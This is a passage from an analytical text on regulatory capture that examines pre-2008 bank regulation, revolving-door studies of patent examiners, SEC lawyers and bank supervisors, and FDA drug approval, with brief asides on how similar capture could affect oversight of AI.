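The minimum depends on how risky regulators consider each kind of asset. Under the international rules called Basel I, every mortgage counted as exactly half as risky as a commercial loan. In simplified form:

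capital needed = 0.08 × *w* × *A*

Here *A* is the amount of the asset and *w* is its risk weight, which is 1 for a commercial loan and 0.5 for a mortgage. Suppose regulators give a weight of 0.2 to a structured product, a security a bank makes by pooling loans and dividing the payments from them.

| Asset | Risk weight | Amount that $8 of capital can support | Loss that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
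| Commercial loans | 1 | $100 | 8% |
| Mortgages | 0.5 | $200 | 4% |
| Structured product | 0.2 | $500 | 1.6% |

A risk weight therefore defines how hazardous an asset is for regulatory purposes, without anyone having to announce that the asset is safe. A weight of zero would treat it as riskless. Mistakes also tend to grow, because a weight that is too low encourages banks to buy more of the asset whose risk regulators have underestimated.

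As Kwak recounts, all four main federal banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements for structured products, which let banks expand that business without setting aside much capital. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own models. In return the SEC gained new powers to oversee those banks, but it hardly used them.

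Banks often used "value at risk" models. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99 per cent level, its model predicts a larger loss on only one trading day in 100. The figure does not show whether the loss on that day would be $11 million or $1 billion. It also depends on which years of data the modellers use. A model built on a decade of rising house prices will give a national fall a very low probability, much as Japan's tsunami method made little allowance for earthquakes larger than any on record.

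### Late fees and 2,700 letters

Regulators also removed protections for customers, in one case by broadening the definition of "interest". In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said were illegal in her state. Under federal law, only the state where a bank had its credit card business could regulate the interest it charged, and Citibank had chosen South Dakota for its favourable rules. During the lawsuit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, so California's limits did not apply.

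In 2003 the OCC proposed two rules that would let federal law override more state law. It received over 2,700 comment letters. The great majority of the individually written letters opposed the rules, as did most letters from every category of respondent except one part of the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the override.

The letters show that the OCC had heard the objections, so unlike the committee on workplace chemicals, it was not short of outside evidence. The objections do not prove the OCC wrong, since people who dislike a proposal are more likely to write. The OCC also had a reasonable argument that complying with fifty sets of state rules raises the cost of credit for everyone.

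Kwak finds other decisions harder to defend. The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank and a bank supervisor, declined to check whether nonbank mortgage lenders obeyed consumer protection law, even though the relevant 1994 act applied to mortgages with certain terms, whoever made them. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to look healthier than it was. The agency depended on fees from the firms it regulated and seems to have courted them with promises of lax treatment. Material interest is enough to explain its conduct, so no psychological explanation is needed.

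### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter, a founding member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, made the best-known accusation of cognitive capture. In *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), a paper for the Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he wrote that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". He thought officials had absorbed the financial industry's aims, fears and view of reality "as if by osmosis", and did not accuse anyone of taking bribes. He knew the usual economic explanation, that a small industry organises more easily than the public, but preferred one based on how people behave in small groups.

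Part of Buiter's evidence was that the Fed had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points in a year, which he considered excessive. The cut he found most suspicious was the one of 0.75 points on 22 January 2008, which the Fed had agreed at an unscheduled meeting the day before. He saw no news that could have prompted it except falling share prices and fear in the markets. He added that the fall in European shares might have come partly from one French bank, Société Générale, selling off a rogue trader's positions.

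Buiter also objected to the terms on which the Fed helped banks. When the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to fail in March 2008, JPMorgan Chase bought it with the Fed's support, and Bear Stearns' shareholders received $10 a share. The Fed lent $29 billion against $30 billion of Bear Stearns' worst assets, and JPMorgan would absorb only the first $1 billion of losses. Buiter argued that the government could instead have nationalised Bear Stearns, or taken it over under a special insolvency regime and dismissed its top managers without a payoff. When investment banks borrowed from the Fed's new lending schemes, a clearing firm acting for the borrower valued the collateral, which encouraged generous valuations.

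The rate cuts are weak evidence of capture, as Buiter partly conceded. Falling share prices make households poorer, discourage companies from investing, and can be an early sign of recession, so a central bank that cared only about jobs and inflation would sometimes cut rates when shares fell. To show capture, one would have to show that the Fed cut rates by more than such a bank would have. Buiter concluded that it did, based on his own judgement of past episodes.

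His comparison with other central banks is not decisive either. He suspected that the Fed had done worse than the European Central Bank and the Bank of England at discouraging future recklessness because it was the only one of the three that supervised banks, and so was closer to them. But in his revised paper he thought it "quite likely" that the European Central Bank had also encouraged reckless lending, even though it had no supervisory role. He also listed six analytical errors at the Fed, such as exaggerating the effect of house prices on the economy. Those errors could explain much of its behaviour without capture.

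### Blinder's defence

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, was one of the two discussants of Buiter's paper. Fraher and Lanman's report for Bloomberg, reposted as *The Fed's Fatal Attraction with Wall Street Is a Source of Policy Error* (2008), quotes him as calling the Fed's performance "pretty good under the circumstances". He defended its rescues with a parable, which Credit Writedowns' *Ben Bernanke* reproduces. A Dutch boy is about to plug a leaking dike with his finger when he remembers his lesson about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks if they expect a rescue. He reasons that the builders did shoddy work and that the residents were foolish to live on a floodplain, so he walks on. The dike bursts and everybody drowns, including the boy. In Blinder's other version, the boy keeps his finger in the hole until help comes.

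In a footnote to his revised paper, Buiter wrote that Blinder had shown that one could be "both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance". Blinder's parable of the boy and the dike is a good argument for plugging the hole, but Buiter accepted that the Fed had done many things right in the immediate emergency. He objected that its terms were too generous to the banks. The Fed could have stepped in and still charged the banks for its help.

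Buiter had accused the Fed of six errors, including overestimating how much a shrinking financial sector would hurt the wider economy. He dated the revision 14 September 2008, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the next day. The deep recession that followed supported Blinder on this point, because the Fed's fears no longer looked merely adopted from Wall Street. Buiter's criticism of the rescue terms is less affected, since a worse crisis does not justify paying shareholders.

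Most of Buiter's evidence also concerns how the Fed behaved once markets were in trouble, so it does little to explain why regulators had considered structured products safe.

### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak offers a fuller account of how an official might come to share an industry's outlook. The first of his three mechanisms is identity. People tend to favour those they see as part of their own group, even when they gain nothing from it. Lorenz Goette and colleagues tested this in the Swiss army, which had assigned officer trainees to platoons at random. Trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and treated them more honestly. Because the assignment was random, this difference could not have come from trainees choosing to join people like themselves. In a separate experiment, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that people were also less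 willing to punish members of their own group, which matters for officials whose job includes punishing firms.

Many financial officials and lobbyists were the same kind of people at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. How officials saw their job also mattered. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more receptive to the case for classing late fees as interest than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want those borrowers to be better off.

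Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. Congress then created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When members of its start-up team visited a large financial institution, an executive introduced himself to a man he mistook for a team member. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked on site for the institution's existing regulator.

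Kwak's second mechanism is status. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and then publicly named some of them "stars", effectively at random, though the participants thought the award reflected their scores. The participants then played a game in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers offered more to the stars. People also copy those they admire in matters where the admired person has no special knowledge. Kwak mentions a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters more than to others on public affairs.

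Bankers had plenty of status to exploit. Regulators in New York and Washington could see how much money they made, and at one point financial firms were hiring 40 per cent of the Princeton graduates who went straight into work. Finance had also become highly mathematical, and Nobel Prize winners were among the advocates of efficient markets. An official who could not follow the mathematics of value at risk had to choose between Basel I's crude weights, which everybody knew were wrong, and models that famous economists endorsed. Choosing the models was defensible, because the opinion of leading economists is often a reasonable guide to what is true. It also let the official feel up to date, and even the official would find it hard to say how much each reason had counted.

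Relationships are the third mechanism. People care what others think of them, especially people they will meet again. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues immediately behind them, who could watch them work, but not when their shifts rarely overlapped. In a laboratory game, Steven Tadelis found that people cooperated less when their partners could not see what they had done, even though he randomly reshuffled the pairs and often kept them anonymous, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

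Regulators met bankers far more often than they met the banks' customers. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said that of 475 recent meetings on new rules, more than 90 per cent were probably with large institutions or corporations. A coalition of hundreds of campaigning groups had joined the debate in Congress, but it could not keep seeking meetings with agencies every month. Kwak also quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who felt more sympathy for US Treasury officials after a meeting there and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit on offer was cookies.

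These mechanisms need not favour industry. If an environmental agency's recruits joined to protect the environment, and its officials meet environmental groups about as often as they meet industry, identity and friendship could favour the environmental groups instead. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the industry's representatives and mix with them, when the industry has high status and an appealing social purpose, and when the issues are technical. By that reasoning, people deciding which AI capabilities are dangerous would be vulnerable to cultural capture if they came from the same laboratories as the developers and admired the developers' work.

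### Why outcomes cannot prove it

The experiments show that identity, status and relationships can influence behaviour, but mostly in games with small sums at stake. They do not measure how much these factors influenced a capital rule. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a regulatory outcome. A person always has several possible reasons for a belief, and researchers cannot randomly assign social ties to the Fed's governors.

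He does not claim that it was the main cause of deregulation either. People have always had groups, status and friends, so these alone cannot explain why regulation changed when it did. He argues that their influence grew because new products such as complex derivatives raised questions that existing rules did not answer, bankers' pay pulled far ahead of officials' pay, and the industry spent more on lobbying. This is plausible, but similar changes would also have strengthened ordinary material capture.

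Self-interest and sincere belief can work together. An official who hopes to work for a bank one day may not want to think of herself as selling favours. If she comes to believe that free markets help everyone, she can side with the banks without discomfort. Her belief would be sincere, even though self-interest had made it easier to hold.

Cultural capture meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture only if the banks deliberately cultivated their regulators' sympathy, rather than gaining it through years of working with them.

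### What the Fed was thinking

Stephen Golub and his co-authors read the Fed's public documents and policy meeting transcripts from before the crisis. They found that policymakers and staff knew about risky mortgage lending, structured products and derivatives, but paid them little attention.

In their summary for VoxEU, they report searching 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 for mentions of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had caused alarm across the financial system. Only 12 mentioned it. They concluded that capture had "limited validity" as an explanation for the Fed's failure to anticipate the crisis. They were equally unconvinced by other common explanations, namely free-market ideology, reliance on abstract models and a narrow focus on inflation. That made the inertia of the institution itself a more likely explanation.

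The study is good evidence that the Fed did not simply lack information. It is weaker evidence against cognitive capture, because an official who had absorbed Wall Street's confidence would also have written little about Wall Street's dangers. A better test would compare the Fed's attention to risks that worried bankers with its attention to risks that mainly threatened other people. General inertia should reduce attention to both kinds of risk, while cognitive capture should mostly reduce attention to the second.

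Buiter had used the 1998 episode as evidence for his argument, since the Fed cut rates after the hedge fund's troubles. The two findings are compatible, because an institution can react strongly to market distress and then take little interest in its cause.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, directly measured how much supervisors identified with the financial sector. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank, where both worked, and at the Dutch authority for market conduct. Their results cover 254 supervisors, who had spent an average of 4.9 years in the financial sector before joining.

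Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.22, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with finance. Other questions measured how strongly respondents identified with being a supervisor, and the average was 4.47. The survey measured performance by asking respondents how their boss would rate their work.

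Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with it more. Those who identified with it more reported lower performance, once Veltrop and de Haan had allowed for professional identity and several other differences. Professional identity also changed the size of this link. Their estimates imply:

link between identifying with finance and performance = −0.20 + 0.17 × *P*

Supervisors who identify more strongly with finance report lower performance, mainly when their professional identity is weak. If their professional identity is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) below average, identifying with finance one standard deviation more strongly goes with reported performance 0.37 standard deviations lower. If their professional identity is one standard deviation above average, the difference is only 0.03. An agency might therefore be able to hire people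 from banks safely if it also gave them a strong sense of their new profession.

The evidence for this is thin, though it would be useful if it held up. The unadjusted correlation between identifying with finance and performance was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession, and people with a strong professional identity reported better performance. Identifying with finance is clearly linked to worse performance only among supervisors with equally strong professional identities.

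The estimated effect of a career in finance is also tiny. An extra 6.4 years in finance (one standard deviation) is associated with about 0.18 standard deviations more identification. Multiplying this by −0.17, the average link between identification and performance, gives a fall in performance of 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly 0.02 points on the seven-point scale.

More seriously, the survey did not measure leniency toward banks. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry were more lenient, but their data cover only self-reported performance. If an entire agency had adopted the banks' outlook, a lenient supervisor might correctly expect an excellent rating from an equally lenient boss, so the measure would miss the most complete cases of cognitive capture.

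Their advice about rotating staff does not follow from their results either. They say that time spent at the agency did not affect identification with finance, so rotation would not help. But their regression shows that longer-serving supervisors identified with finance slightly more, and the link was statistically significant. This could mean that contact with banks gradually changes people, or that supervisors who sympathise with banks stay longer, and a single survey cannot show which.

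### Error, economics and politics

Kwak argues that if the regulators had simply been wrong, their mistakes should not have favoured the banks so consistently. If ten mistakes were independent and each was equally likely to help or hurt the industry, the chance that all ten would help it is 1 in 1,024.

But many of the decisions rested on the same theory, that financial markets mostly price risk correctly and allocate money well. If that theory was wrong, every decision based on it could err in the banks' favour without any influence from the banks. The fact that the mistakes favoured the banks is therefore weaker evidence of capture than it seems.

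The theory had real academic support, so officials could believe it without having friends in banking. But regulators also had access to good research against it. The economist Robert Shiller had shown that markets are not always efficient and that housing bubbles can occur. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned at the Fed's own Jackson Hole conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. Cultural capture could help explain why officials gave so much more weight to economists who supported the theory, but so could experts' ordinary reluctance to abandon a theory that has served them well for years.

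Political pressure explains some of the record more simply. From Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents could appoint officials who already wanted to loosen the rules, and well-funded think tanks supplied the arguments. Such officials did not need to pick up their views from the banks once in office. The OCC proposed its late-fee rule in 1995, under a Democratic president, so Republican appointments cannot be the whole explanation. But the two parties might have agreed because both listened to the same economists or took the banks' donations.

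Cultural capture probably helped an already popular theory survive criticism. The evidence does not show that it mattered more than economics or politics, and some of the worst decisions would not have required it.

### Making officials argue the other side

An official who sincerely shares the industry's outlook has no reason to change sides, whereas a corrupt one would do so for a better offer. Kwak suggests regularly exposing officials to people who disagree with them. For example, an agency could appoint a public advocate to represent consumers in its proceedings, or employ a "devil's advocate" to argue against its own proposals. Some experimental evidence supports this approach. When Linda Babcock and colleagues had people playing plaintiffs and defendants list the weaknesses in their own cases, both sides' bias disappeared and they settled more easily.

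Rajan's experience suggests that an occasional speech by an outsider is not enough. A devil's advocate would probably need to be able to demand a written answer before a rule took effect, and to work for someone other than the officials whose work they were criticizing.

Kwak also proposes a longer ban on former officials lobbying their old agencies, to weaken the ties between regulators and banks. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that waiting periods would help much, because the supervisors they surveyed still identified with finance after leaving it. Neither proposal rests on evidence of what officials decided. Researchers can get closer to such evidence by following officials through their careers and checking whether they treated their future employers differently.

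## Patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors: what the revolving door does

In 2004 Darleen Druyun, a senior buyer for the US Air Force, received a nine-month prison sentence. She had approved a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there, as Eckstein, Granov and Shillo recount in *Leave the Door Open?* (2026). Her case is an extreme abuse of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the organisations it regulates. Most of that movement is legal, and it could influence officials in several ways.

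An official might go easy on companies that could hire her. If so, we would expect officials to favour the firms they later join. She might instead be tougher than her colleagues to show employers how good she is, in which case the officials who leave would have the toughest records. Or she might write complicated rules, because companies will later pay for somebody who understands them. Those rules could be strict or lax, but they would be more intricate than necessary.

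### Patent examiners and their future employers

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant one and how much it covers. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney at a private law firm can start on as much as $160,000. Many examiners therefore leave for the law firms that file the applications. When examiners review an application, they know which firm filed it, because the firm's name appears next to their own on the cover page of every letter. Supervisors must approve each decision, but they are busy and usually do.

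Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and to any firms those examiners later joined. The patent office granted 63 per cent of the applications. Examiners who later went into private practice handled 7 per cent of all the applications.

Their model of an examiner's decision is:

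*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is the protection the examiner gives a firm and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms make up the protection she honestly thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that *θ* (theta) is greater than zero. But *η* (eta) may be linked to *x*. Even if *θ* is zero, an examiner who receives excellent applications from a firm may grant more of them and also decide she would like to work there.

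Some examiners are also more generous than others, and some firms do better with every examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann adjusted for both. Suppose an examiner's grant rate is usually 5 percentage points above her colleagues', and a firm's is usually 3 points above other firms'. With an average grant rate of 63 per cent, we would expect her to grant 71 per cent of that firm's applications. If she grants 79.5 per cent, these two differences don't explain the remaining 8.5 points.

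Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 per cent) higher for firms that later hired them, depending on the adjustments.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

The patent office sorts applications by technology and then assigns them more or less at random to examiners in a specialised unit. An examiner who looks generous to a favourite firm is therefore unlikely to have just chosen its easy applications.

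An examiner might also have granted more patents to her future employer because she admired its work. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded all applications from the firm that eventually hired each examiner and looked at applications from nearby firms. Somebody who took a job in Chicago, for example, had probably considered other firms there. Examiners' grant rates were 4.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they call this somewhat stronger evidence of capture, since a liking for one firm cannot explain it.

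Law firms hired about three times as many examiners in good years, such as 2005, as in bad ones, such as 2009. The extra grants to future employers also varied with the job market, averaging 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones. If examiners favored these firms only because they admired them, the extra grants should not depend on whether the firms were hiring.

Examiners also tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who later left granted more patents to firms near those universities, while those who stayed did not. A run of good applications could not have caused this pattern, because people choose a university long before they examine a patent. However, Tabakovic and Wollmann report 952,162 applications for the main test of this pattern, which they say covered only examiners who later left. Those examiners handled only about 70,000 applications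 in the main sample. This check deserves less weight than the others until somebody explains the mismatch.

The patents themselves are probably the best evidence that future employers weren't simply sending in better applications. Later patents cited theirs 21 to 27 per cent less often than others, whereas better applications should have produced patents that were at least as good. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but examiners also narrowed these patents less. They normally make applicants add qualifying words, about 65 on average to the shortest independent claim, which states what the inventor owns. When the firm later hired the examiner, the applicant added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words.

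Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) point out in *Closing the Revolving Door* that, even when officials aren't seeking jobs, lenient behaviour may attract offers, or firms may choose officials who already sympathise with them. This objection applies to any study that identifies these officials by their later jobs. The hiring-cycle result makes both explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

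An examiner may simply avoid annoying people from whom she will soon want a job, and Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anybody struck a deal. They also found that, excluding patents granted to future or likely employers, those granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 per cent more citations. These may have been some of the office's better examiners, and a ban on joining law firms might have kept them from applying to work there.

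### Lawyers who fight hard, and cases they never bring

Evidence that the revolving door can make enforcement tougher comes from the SEC, the American financial markets regulator. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

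In cases that involved damages, these lawyers won more than their colleagues, but otherwise their records were similar. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, which have good reason to hire lawyers who have been beating them. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than the median, was associated with 28 per cent more in damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

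Some of the evidence pointed to leniency. Lawyers who later joined these specialist firms had weaker results on a few measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In those cases, contacts may have mattered more than a reputation for winning.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so it cannot show whether lawyers quietly dropped others. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop. They reasoned that a lawyer who could not drop such a case might go easy on the defendant later. They found no sign of this, which is reassuring but only indirect evidence that lawyers were not dropping cases.

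More recent research on criminal prosecutors points the other way. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, studied 1,053 federal prosecutors and 1,588 corporate cases from 2001 to mid-2025. They counted an outcome as lenient if the case ended without a guilty plea or trial. Among prosecutors who later went into private practice, the estimated chance of leniency was 37 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the others. The fines in their cases were also about $28,500 smaller. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earned at most about $190,000, while an equity partner at a top law firm earned about $1.9 million.

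Miller and Curry accept that they cannot prove cause and effect, because offices do not assign cases to prosecutors at random. But their result may be compatible with that of deHaan and colleagues. The main difference Miller and Curry found was that prosecutors who later left made more agreements not to prosecute, and deHaan and colleagues could not observe the equivalent decision at the SEC. A lawyer who wants a job at a defence firm might drop some cases and fight the rest hard, which would make her look both reasonable and able.

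An official's previous job can matter too, partly because of shared identity. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found that SEC reviewers were less likely to detect an error in accounts that their former employer had audited, according to McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (2026). The reviewers had nothing to gain from missing the error, and the bias faded over several years. deHaan and colleagues had found no such difference among lawyers who came from private firms, but they had much less data for that test.

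### When bank supervisors leave

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More regulators left for banks when enforcement in their state was intense. If supervisors earned jobs by being lenient, one would expect more to leave when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the pattern fitted "regulatory schooling", in which work at the agency gives people skills that banks want, better than it fitted an exchange of favours.

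The result is weaker than it sounds, because a bank urgently needs someone who understands regulators when they are cracking down, and it might hire a lenient supervisor as readily as a tough one. The data record how many people moved but, unlike the patent records, do not link a supervisor's decisions to the bank that hired her.

Movement between regulation and industry would be hard to stop. About 10 per cent of the people in the sample moved each year, according to Cochrane (2014). Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of those who became regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, compared with only 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

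### Turning down a pay rise

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a way to study officials before they leave. Federal employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, face extra restrictions for a year after leaving, such as a ban on contacting their old agency on behalf of a new employer. An official who hopes to become a lobbyist therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold.

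A study of records on 22 million federal employees found that salaries in 33 agencies clustered just below the level that triggers restrictions on later jobs. An estimated 49 per cent of staff in those agencies gave up pay, an average of $6,400 a year, to avoid the restrictions. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only from 2014. After the financial crisis, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required some agencies to write new rules. Clustering increased by 6 to 10 per cent at those agencies, which suggests that writing rules made an outside career more valuable.

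The change at the SEC also allowed a direct test of leniency. Lawyers above the threshold brought more enforcement actions once the restriction made it harder for them to profit from leaving. This is better evidence about incentives than a comparison of lawyers who left with those who stayed, and it favours the leniency explanation over the one deHaan and colleagues preferred.

The evidence on rules is less convincing. Agencies with clustering issued 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies, and their rules required less paperwork. But those agencies were also more independent and attracted more lobbying, either of which could explain the differences. Fewer rules also don't necessarily mean worse regulation.

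### Officials who profit from complicated rules

Brezis and Cariolle suggest that an official can make herself valuable to companies without favouring anyone. *The revolving door, state connections, and inequality of influence* (2019) describes her knowledge of complicated regulations and her contacts in government as "bureaucratic capital", which she builds up in office and later sells to a company. An earlier version, *The Revolving Door* (2017), more bluntly describes officials creating excessive rules that they would later be paid to explain. Brezis and Cariolle regard this as legal but unethical.

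In their model, an official spends *T* years in office and then *τ* (tau) years in the industry. A company pays her a price *q* each year for each unit of bureaucratic capital. Creating it takes effort, and each extra unit takes more than the last. She does best by creating:

*H* = *T*(*τq*)^(1/*γ*)

*γ* (gamma) represents the institutional constraints on her. If *γ* is 1, doubling the price doubles the amount of capital she creates, but if *γ* is 4, the amount of capital rises by only 19 per cent. A ban on working in the industry for the first two years of a twenty-year second career would reduce *τ* by a tenth. With *γ* at 1, that would reduce *H* by a tenth too.

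Brezis and Cariolle add that large banks can buy more of this capital because they borrow cheaply, since lenders expect the government to rescue them. Among the 20 largest American diversified banks, the top fifth by revenue accounted for about 80 per cent of moves to and from government. Goldman Sachs alone had about 30 per cent of the total stock of bureaucratic capital. These figures show which banks hired former officials, but not whether those officials had made any rule more complicated. The only evidence they offer of that is an anecdote from Israel, where former colleagues said that the central bank's supervisors had often issued "unnecessary directives" before moving to banks.

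There is better evidence that companies want this kind of expertise. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after the rules that applied to them became substantially tighter. An official who helps to tighten a rule may therefore increase demand for her own services, whether or not she intends to.

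Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, tested the theory on the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies whose heads worked in the private sector both before and after the job brought 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year than agencies under other heads, and issued more rules that added regulation. Those heads were also 45 to 60 per cent more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity, as measured by length and by words such as "must", "if" and "or".

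This is hard to reconcile with simple leniency. It supports bureaucratic capital, but also the more favourable possibility that able people with business experience get more done. The measure of complexity also has a problem. Duchin and Wang put the average length of a rule at 408,940 words, which cannot be right for a sample of more than 126,000 rules. The figure looks more like an agency's total for a year. If so, any head who issued more rules would automatically appear to issue more complicated ones.

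### When the job is writing a definition

Eckstein and colleagues argue that the revolving door's effects depend on an official's agency, seniority and destination. The kind of decision probably matters at least as much, because a patent examiner can help one law firm at a time, whereas a committee that sets a safety threshold usually sets it for everyone.

Suppose a committee member persuades her colleagues to relax a threshold, which saves each of 20 companies $10 million. Every company keeps its saving whether or not it later hires her, so none has much reason to reward her with a job. A company has more reason to hire her for her knowledge of how the definition works, which it can't get otherwise.

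Writing a definition is also a poor way to show toughness, unlike winning damages at trial. Committee members share the credit, often anonymously, and it may take decades to find out whether a threshold was right.

The incentive to make rules complicated should therefore dominate when many companies might hire the people who write a definition. This conclusion rests more on reasoning about who gains than on evidence, because the only direct test of complexity here, by Duchin and Wang, has serious weaknesses. If it is right, an official who wanted to sell her expertise would prefer a long list of dangers with detailed exceptions, which might look strict to outsiders. People usually fear a different error, that an official would leave dangers off the list to look after her employers. Some dangers do need detailed definitions, so length alone would not prove that an official was trying to sell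 her expertise.

Leniency would return if only a few companies employed most of the experts in a field. A strict definition would then annoy nearly every possible employer, and the patent examiners' generosity to neighbouring firms suggests that people consider how possible employers will react. Leniency would also return wherever a general definition affected only one company in practice, as when the committee on workplace chemicals set a limit for a substance that only one manufacturer sold.

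Longer waiting periods would probably do little about either problem. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the federal waiting period from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent. They estimate that doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency, although 4.1 per cent fewer people would want the jobs. But catching lenient officials requires decisions that somebody can check, and officials who write a definition may make only one such decision.

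People who move between AI companies and government could write a guardian AI's threat definition and later advise companies on it. Contacts among enforcement officials would be less useful to those companies if a machine did the enforcing, but knowing exactly what it would ignore could be very valuable. Publishing every interpretation and exemption would make that inside knowledge less valuable, but it would also help anyone with dangerous intentions stay just outside the definition.

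## Drug approval in the United States: how capture can be mistaken for something else

Nobody may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress gave the agency this power in 1938, and since 1962 companies have had to show that their drugs are effective as well as safe. In *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), Carpenter concedes that an agency with this power at first seems an obvious candidate for capture.

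The approval record seems to support the suspicion of capture. Mary Olson studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found that companies with more employees and more applications got faster decisions. Another economist found that the 1962 requirements reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Stigler advised researchers to deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Following that advice here would mean concluding that big companies had shaped the process for their own benefit.

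Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, argued that this inference is invalid. He showed mathematically that a regulator could favour larger and older companies even if all companies had the same political influence and made equally good products.

### An agency with a reputation to protect

The regulator in Carpenter's model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. The FDA had good reason to value its reputation, because its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, helped it win wider powers in 1962. If a drug harms people after approval, the agency loses some of this reputation, and withdrawing the drug doesn't restore it, because people conclude that the agency made a bad decision. Delaying a decision lets the agency learn more, but patients and companies press it for a quick answer.

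The agency therefore shouldn't approve a drug as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In simplified form, it approves when:

estimated danger + margin for uncertainty ≤ political benefit of approval

The margin shrinks as trial results come in. It would exist even if officials were indifferent to risk, because the agency would still wait while further evidence could change its decision.

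Familiar companies have an advantage because the agency has reviewed their earlier drugs, so it is less uncertain about the next one and starts with a smaller margin. Carpenter shows that this advantage can outweigh a safety record somewhat worse than average. The advantage fades in a long review, once the trial data matter more than what the agency knew at the start.

Companies that are first to treat a disease benefit for a different reason. The political benefit of approving a drug depends on how many patients still lack a treatment and how well they and their allies organise. Carpenter assumes that patients who have a tolerable drug stop pressing the FDA for another, even if the next one would be better or cheaper. He points to AIDS activists, who swamped the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI. The agency then approved it quickly. The activists chained themselves up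 at the New York Stock Exchange instead when they were angry about the price of AZT, an existing AIDS drug, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. Large companies are often the first to treat a disease because they can better afford to.

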